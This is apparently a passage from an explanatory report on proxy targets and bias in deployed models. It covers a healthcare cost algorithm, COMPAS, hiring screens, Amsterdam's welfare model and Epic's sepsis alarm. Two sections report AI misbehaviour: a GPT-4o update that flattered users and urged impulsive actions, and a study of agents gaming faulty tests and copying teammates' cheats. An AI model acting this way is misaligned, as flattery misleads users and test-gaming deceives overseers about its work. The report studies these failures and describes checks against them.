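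That rise shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital should not expect the same rise from a new label. The swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have during the year, data no model could have had beforehand. The researchers tested new labels separately, by training three models of their own that differed only in what they predicted. Avoidable cost here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

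| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model did best at predicting its own label, but none did badly at predicting the others. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three. But the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

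Doctors helped decide who enrolled, and they had information from each patient's records and claims as well as the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors' judgement therefore corrected little, if any, of the disparity.

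### What the developer did next

Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis. The company then replicated the result on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company began working on solutions together. They kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to put similar improvements into a later version of the product.

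The paper did not name the company, but reporters soon identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and the product as Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It said the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which doctors could then address.

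The reply described the model accurately, but it did not address why a hospital should choose patients for extra care by their expected cost.

Optum was following common practice. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. In 2020 the news site STAT reported that several algorithms in use at hospitals across the country had the same problem, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020). The 84% improvement in a joint experiment is good evidence that developers can fix this kind of bias. It is much weaker evidence that they have done so, and in February 2024 Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use.

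### When a measure becomes a target

In the care-management case, the gap between cost and need was already in the records, and more training could not have closed it. Nobody was trying to raise patients' costs. When a system does act to raise a measure, it can create a gap between that measure and the intended goal, even if the two matched closely before.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this happens.

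The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs only noise. Suppose users' approval of an answer, M, is the sum of how useful the answer is, G, and of something unrelated such as the user's mood, N. If G and N are independent and normally distributed around zero, then among answers with an approval of m the average usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=m\cdot\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

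where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ measure how much usefulness and mood vary. If they vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average for approval is only 2 points above average for usefulness. Choosing the best-liked answers still helps, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

Extremal Goodhart is more serious, because a relation that holds for ordinary cases can fail at the extremes. Among typical answers, the warmer ones may also be more helpful, but an answer consisting entirely of praise is not helpful. Training for ever higher approval leads to answers unlike any that people had rated before, so the training itself causes a distribution shift.

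In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal go together because something else causes both. Patients who recover quickly leave hospital early, so short stays are a sign of good care. Discharging people sooner to meet a target for short stays does not make them recover faster.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who knows what the measure is and has their own reasons to raise it. A job applicant who learns that software screens CVs for certain words can add those words without acquiring the skills.

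The variants often occur together. Testing the measure against the goal before launch can reveal a bad label, but it may miss a gap between the two that appears only when someone starts optimising for the measure.

### Training a chatbot on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

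OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

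The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company had to weigh their impressions against the positive test results. It released the model and later called that decision wrong.

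The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test that measures whether people are pleased. The testers could notice the change because they judged the answers directly against a written description of how the model should behave.

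The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

It is uncertain how much of this the thumbs signal caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The case is still good evidence that a model can win approval in tests while behaving in ways its developer had explicitly tried to discourage.

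### Agents that pass the test by cheating

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. For example, an AI agent may write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined whether agents that work together pick up reward hacking from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs fixed in advance, involving 20,111 agents on six frontier models. About 16,000 of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

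Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the problem.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each member's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The main reason was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams, 4 of 68 did. Both sets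 of instructions banned cheating, so telling the agents how the system scored their work had a large effect.

When a teammate's cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats and their reviews still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

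Some of this carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the file for that problem was empty. Agents that had never seen one cheated 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams that received a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the system had labelled a cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat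 had no label.

Vaid suggests two explanations, and both probably apply. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. The shared file also gives agents working code that passes a test they could not pass honestly, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

The setting was extreme. No honest solution could pass, every task was programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often deployed agents cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking is a poor basis for choosing a model. The experiments do show that behaviour can change greatly with no change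 to the model, and that testing an agent alone can miss this. A manager who tracks only the pass rate would mistake the spread of cheating through a team of agents for an improvement.

### What makes a proxy acceptable

A developer accused of using the wrong target can fairly answer that most targets are proxies. Even the count of chronic conditions, the better label in the care-management study, depends on doctors diagnosing them. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the count may understate their illnesses more. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice in some respects, because the programmes are partly meant to save money and patients with high future costs might benefit most.

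The answer works only if all proxies are equally bad, and the care-management results show that some are worse than others. Whether a proxy is good enough also depends on its use. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to predict cost itself, so a cost model is right for that purpose. The same model is a problem when a hospital uses it to decide who is sickest.

The kind of error matters more than the amount. If cost overstated some patients' needs and understated others' at random, a programme that used it would waste places, but no group would lose out systematically. In the care-management algorithm, the error varied with race. Obermeyer points out that the same error would affect anyone who has trouble getting care, including poorer and rural patients. A deployer therefore needs to know whether the gap between proxy and goal is larger for some groups than for others, which overall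 accuracy does not show.

Finding out whether a model has the wrong target requires a better measure of the goal for at least a sample of cases, which can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes a method for comparing possible labels. Its developers tested it on cost and chronic conditions using the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Operators don't need statistics to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, a question included in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*.

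Anyone who questions a model's target has to know what the target is. Obermeyer says that many developers sell cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs", and wants developers to be required to state what their algorithms predict. Independent evaluators would then test that prediction, overall and for each protected group, without needing to see inside the model. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests.) An accurate name would also help the nurse or doctor who sees only a score and its title. Someone who reads "predicted cost" has a reason to ask about patients who are ill but have low costs.

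If a system or the people around it will try to raise the measure, the deployer also needs a check that is not part of the target. Vaid recommends accepting agents' code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. OpenAI now says it will hold back a release if testers' impressions are poor, even when its metrics look good. Such checks can also lose their value if developers start training models to pass them.

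An audit may not help if it takes the target for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives were considered, and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. They overstate the benefit of a better label by attributing the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with need. But the study of the algorithm supports their main point, because an audit that compared predicted with actual costs for Black and white patients would have found the algorithm close to fair.

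An audit's scope matters more than its timing. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm already in use, years after its developer had chosen the target, and found the problem because they could compare its scores with patients' health. An auditor with only the insurers' cost records and the algorithm's predictions could not have made that comparison.

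## How biased training data produces unequal errors

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail one group badly. Suppose a model makes decisions about 1,000 people. It is wrong for 5% of the 900 people in the larger group and 25% of the 100 in the smaller one. It therefore makes 45 errors in the larger group and 25 in the smaller, 70 in all, and is 93% accurate. Yet someone in the smaller group is five times as likely to get a wrong decision as someone in the larger one.

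Overall accuracy can rise even when the smaller group's error rate gets worse. If a new version cuts the larger group's error rate to 4% and raises the smaller group's to 30%, total errors fall to 66 and accuracy rises to 93.4%. A developer who compared the versions by accuracy alone would choose the new one.

People who use the model are unlikely to notice the difference. A caseworker who reviewed 40 random decisions would expect to find about two errors among 36 people from the larger group and one error among four people from the smaller group. That is too few errors to infer a fivefold difference in error rates.

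### How the data cause unequal errors

One cause of unequal errors is having too few examples of one group. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have some illness. An estimate of that rate from 900 examples will typically be off by about one percentage point, but an estimate from 100 examples will be off by about three. A model learns many such relations, all of them less reliably for the group with fewer examples. Collecting more data from that group usually helps.

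More data will not help if the labels record past discrimination. Suppose 20% of applications to a welfare office contain serious mistakes, and the rate is the same for migrants and other applicants. Caseworkers mark all of these as suspicious, but they also wrongly mark 10% of the migrants' correct applications. As a result, 28 of every 100 migrants have a "suspicious" label, compared with 20 of every 100 other applicants. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly will wrongly flag eight of every 100 migrants, and a test against the same labels will show no errors. The care-management algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness had a similar fault.

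Adjusting biased labels until the groups look equal can hide the bias. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal success rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which compare how employers respond to matched fictitious applications.

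A model can also disadvantage people whose features are measured less accurately. Suppose an employer uses a test to estimate skill, and skill is distributed identically in two groups. Group A takes a test that measures skill exactly. Group B takes a shorter version, in which random error varies as much as skill does. The best estimate of a group B member's skill is then half as far from the average as their test result, by the same arithmetic as for noisy approval ratings. If the employer interviews everyone whose estimated skill is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, it will interview 6.7% of group A and 1.7% of group B.

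The estimates for group B are closer to the middle, so few of them reach a high threshold, even though they are not too low on average. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports this pattern in a case study, where groups that were harder to predict tended to get less extreme scores. This makes them likely to be under-represented when a system selects the people with the highest scores.

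Feedback can make any of these problems worse, because a system's decisions affect the data that developers use to train its next version. Suppose two groups of equal size make mistakes in 10% of their applications, but an office investigates 300 applications from group A and only 100 from group B. It finds 30 mistakes in group A and 10 in group B. If the developer treats every uninvestigated application as correct, the model learns that group A is three times as risky. The office then uses the model to choose whom to investigate, finds more mistakes in group A, and takes this as evidence that the model is right. Investigating some applications at random would break this loop by providing data that the model did not influence.

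The Dutch government used a self-learning algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International describes a discriminatory loop in which the algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

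### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Developers often respond to the risk of bias by removing race or sex from the inputs, but other features can reveal them, just as last year's bills revealed a patient's group in the hospital example. Suppose a company's records contain 50 unrelated facts about each person, such as a hobby or a type of previous job, and each fact is true of 60% of women and 40% of men. Each fact alone is a poor guide to a person's sex, but someone who counted how many were true of each person could guess correctly about 92% of the time. A model can use these facts without explicitly guessing anyone's sex, because if the labels favour men, training will increase the weight of features that men tend to share.

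A language model that reads whole CVs has even more information to use. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites work by An and colleagues in which changing only the applicant's name in the prompt shifted the models' hiring decisions.

Removing all information about a person's group can also remove the information needed to predict the outcome. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove this for features that reveal nothing about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome. If the outcome is more common in one group than the other, these features reveal nothing about the outcome either. Developers can remove some of the group information and keep some of the predictive power, but they have to choose how much of each to keep.

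Leaving out a characteristic such as sex can make a model unfair. COMPAS is a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61.2% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. A judge who assumed the rating meant the same for both would overestimate the women's risk. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but the Florida county that ProPublica studied did not use it.

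A deployer that deletes race and sex from all its records can no longer compare error rates by race or sex. It can instead keep this data for testing and leave it out of the model's inputs.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, a US news organisation, published its study of COMPAS in 2016. It had obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as higher risk. These were the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

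| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated at higher risk of reoffending. The tool's mistakes about white defendants tended to understate their risk.

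Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate, so a judge who relied on the score would have no reason to treat them differently. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the US courts, argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made a data-processing error that raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. But correcting the error barely changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its main accusation.

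### Why the measures conflict

The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Write Y = 1 if a person reoffends and Y = 0 if not, Ŷ = 1 if the system flags them as high risk, and S for their score. For two groups, a and b, equal false-positive rates require

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,b)$$

Equal false-negative rates require

$$P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,a)=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,b)$$

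Equal calibration requires, for every score s,

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,b)$$

The error rates start from the outcome, as sensitivity does, and calibration starts from the rating, as PPV does.

A small example shows why a system usually cannot satisfy all of these. Suppose a score has only two values, high and low. In both groups, 70% of the people rated high reoffend and 20% of those rated low do, so the score is equally calibrated. But half of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B:

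| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high | 60, of whom 42 reoffend | 20, of whom 14 reoffend |
| Rated low | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| False-positive rate | 18 of 50, or 36% | 6 of 70, or 9% |
| False-negative rate | 8 of 50, or 16% | 16 of 30, or 53% |

People in group A who will never reoffend are four times as likely to get a high rating as their counterparts in the other group, although nobody designed the score to disadvantage them. A larger share of group A reoffends, so more of the group must be rated high for a high rating to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, and some of those extra people would not have reoffended.

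A developer could instead make every error rate 20%. In group A, the system would then flag 40 people who reoffend and 10 who do not, so 80% of the flags would be right. In group B, it would flag 24 who reoffend and 14 who do not, so only 63% would be right. A judge would have a reason to treat a flag differently depending on the person's group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the conflict in one equation. With p for the share of a group who reoffend (the base rate) and FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates,

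$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

This rearranges the formula used earlier to show how PPV falls as prevalence falls. Here p is the prevalence, 1 − FNR is the sensitivity and 1 − FPR is the specificity. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a perfect predictor, which has no false positives in either group.

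The equation accounts for much of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS's PPV and false-negative rate for white defendants had matched those for Black defendants, the white false-positive rate would have been 27%, still far below the Black rate of 45%. Chouldechova also shows that raising the threshold would not have removed the imbalance.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with any number of values. If a score is calibrated in both groups, people with the same outcome can have the same average score in each group only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A score can come close to meeting all these conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

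Developers can still make the conflict smaller by making better predictions. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for a score whose probabilities are accurate across the whole population,

$$\text{miscalibration}+\text{imbalance}=\text{MSE}\times\big[P(a\mid Y=1)-P(a\mid Y=0)\big]$$

Miscalibration here is a weighted difference between the groups' outcomes at the same score, and imbalance is a weighted difference between their scores given the same outcome. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. In the small example, the right-hand side is 0.18 × (0.625 − 0.417) = 0.0375, all of it imbalance because the score is calibrated. Halving the MSE would halve the total. In tests on standard datasets, many techniques for making models fairer mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness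 for the other, and those that made predictions less accurate tended to increase the total. The total can be misleading because unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out.

Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most for each use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, because the main harm is to people the test misses. For a decision to detain someone, it favours equal false-positive rates, because a false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it favours calibration.

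No fairness measure can correct for bad labels in the data. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute counted new arrests rather than new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate the difference in how often the two groups commit crimes.

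### Hiring tools that passed a pooled check

Choosing a measure also means choosing which decisions to count together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,197,168 job applications that one company, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these positions play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The label is therefore closer to "plays like our current staff" than to "would do the job well". The model gets no information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Applicants who score below 0.5 get a "do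 not recommend" rating, which usually means no person considers them further.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, so the tools pass. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled figures.

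Bommasani and colleagues got different results when they checked each position separately, which is the method in US guidelines for assessing an employer. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed both parts of the test and so had an adverse impact on them. These positions attracted 25.9% of applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these attracted 14.7% of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

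The disparities also varied by occupation. For Black applicants, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions failed the test, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

Bana explained how pooling results across jobs can hide bias in an interview for Dunham's (2026) *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might favour one group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. As an invented example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The model recommends 80 Black and 60 white applicants for the warehouse, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for finance. Overall, it recommends 120 of the 200 applicants in each group, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1, but in finance it is 0.67.

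Bana said this was roughly what the team had found, but judging by the paper's figures, dilution probably mattered more than cancelling. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. If nine employers recommend 60% of each group and a tenth recommends 60% of white applicants but 30% of Black applicants, the pooled ratio is 0.95, which hides the tenth employer's disparity even though no employer favours Black applicants.

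Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the problem, because most applicants did not state their race and the study excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not establish that an employer broke the law or that a fairer model would have worked as well. The pymetrics games may also behave differently from software that reads CVs.

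Still, an employer that receives a vendor's pooled result learns little about its own vacancies. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to call for auditors to merge data from several employers, which would hide the disparities the study found.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most deployers to avoid bias. Its welfare office wanted a model to choose which benefit applications to investigate, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more mistakes. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit an applicant's home, so a wrong flag harms the applicant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the resulting model, Smart Check, using test results that the city supplied.

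The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group, so that needless investigations would fall evenly.

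In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had investigators check its flags, with no consequences for the applicants. The model did not use nationality as an input, but it wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. However, 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. By that measure the Dutch were worse off, which can happen when the groups' base rates differ.

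The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. Among applications labelled as not worth investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But other gaps grew, including the difference in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, as the city had not corrected for parenthood.

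In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports more favourably that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the city could not determine whether it discriminated.

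More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. This difference probably left the model's threshold too low, which would explain the excess of flags. Raising the threshold would have been easy. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may account for part of it, because dividing 1,600 applications by group and then by outcome leaves small numbers. The applicants may also have changed since the earlier test.

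In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Some critics had objected from the start, and better test results would not have satisfied them. In 2022, a council that represented benefit recipients told the city to abandon the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that equalising results by nationality could still leave the model unfair to groups such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas.

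### Compared with human decisions

Amsterdam's process was still biased after the city stopped using Smart Check. The city had also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which deployers rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, was written before the pilot results and states that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

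This is good evidence that a model can be fairer than the people it replaces, at least on the data its developers use to correct it. It is weaker evidence about live use, because the model took over all of the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. City staff also decided which flags had been wrong, and any bias in their judgement would affect the comparison.

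People also face the conflict between fairness measures, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof applies to any method of assigning risk, including a panel of human experts. But a model's decisions are easier to measure than people's. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 hiring models to find out what would have happened if everyone had applied everywhere, which nobody could do with 495 recruiters. A developer that finds a fault in a model can also sometimes correct it for everyone, as the joint experiment on the care-management algorithm suggested.

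Research on hiring algorithms has mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people who used an algorithm's recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone. They also cite a large experiment with fictitious CVs, in which applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in 7% of positions. The figure in their own data is 10.6%, but the two are not comparable because the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, while nobody knows how the real ones compared.

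When many employers use the same vendor's models, an applicant whom the models rate badly may face the same obstacle at each one, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants. Among people who applied to ten positions screened by pymetrics, 4% got a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than independent decisions would have produced. In the experiment with fictitious CVs, the number of candidates rejected everywhere was about what would be expected by chance.

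The case for using a model whose bias has been measured therefore depends on the deployer continuing to measure it and comparing it with the human process over the same period. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

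## A sepsis alarm in US hospitals, 2018 to 2026

Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, the records software vendor, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Independent researchers have since tested two versions of it and reported AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Some of that spread comes from real differences between the versions and between hospitals, but much of it comes from choices about what to count as sepsis and which scores to include.

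### What version 1 learned to predict

Version 1 is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The score is updated every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's director of nursing said the model had 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and medication orders. Antibiotics were among the inputs.

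Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher who helped test the model, describes how Epic labelled sepsis cases in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

Both parts of this label are proxies. Billing habits differ between hospitals and departments, and the time of an intervention shows when a doctor suspected sepsis, which may be hours after the patient became ill. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the patient appeared in the training data as not having sepsis.

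A model with this label and these inputs can do well by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2pm and orders antibiotics. At 2.15pm the model processes the order and its score rises above the alert threshold. At 5pm the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who measures the time from the alert to 5pm will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor ordered antibiotics before the alert.

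A rough calculation shows how much leakage can inflate a model's measured performance. In one large group of Michigan patients, doctors ordered antibiotics in 76% of the stays with sepsis. If they also did so in 20% of the other stays, a rule that flagged patients solely by whether they had an antibiotic order would have an AUROC of 0.78. Epic advertised 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Before doctors ordered any antibiotics, the rule would give every patient the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

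### Two tests in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The test used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

The researchers set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It flagged the other 843, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis) was 12%. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of those 843 stays, or about one in 38 of all flagged stays.

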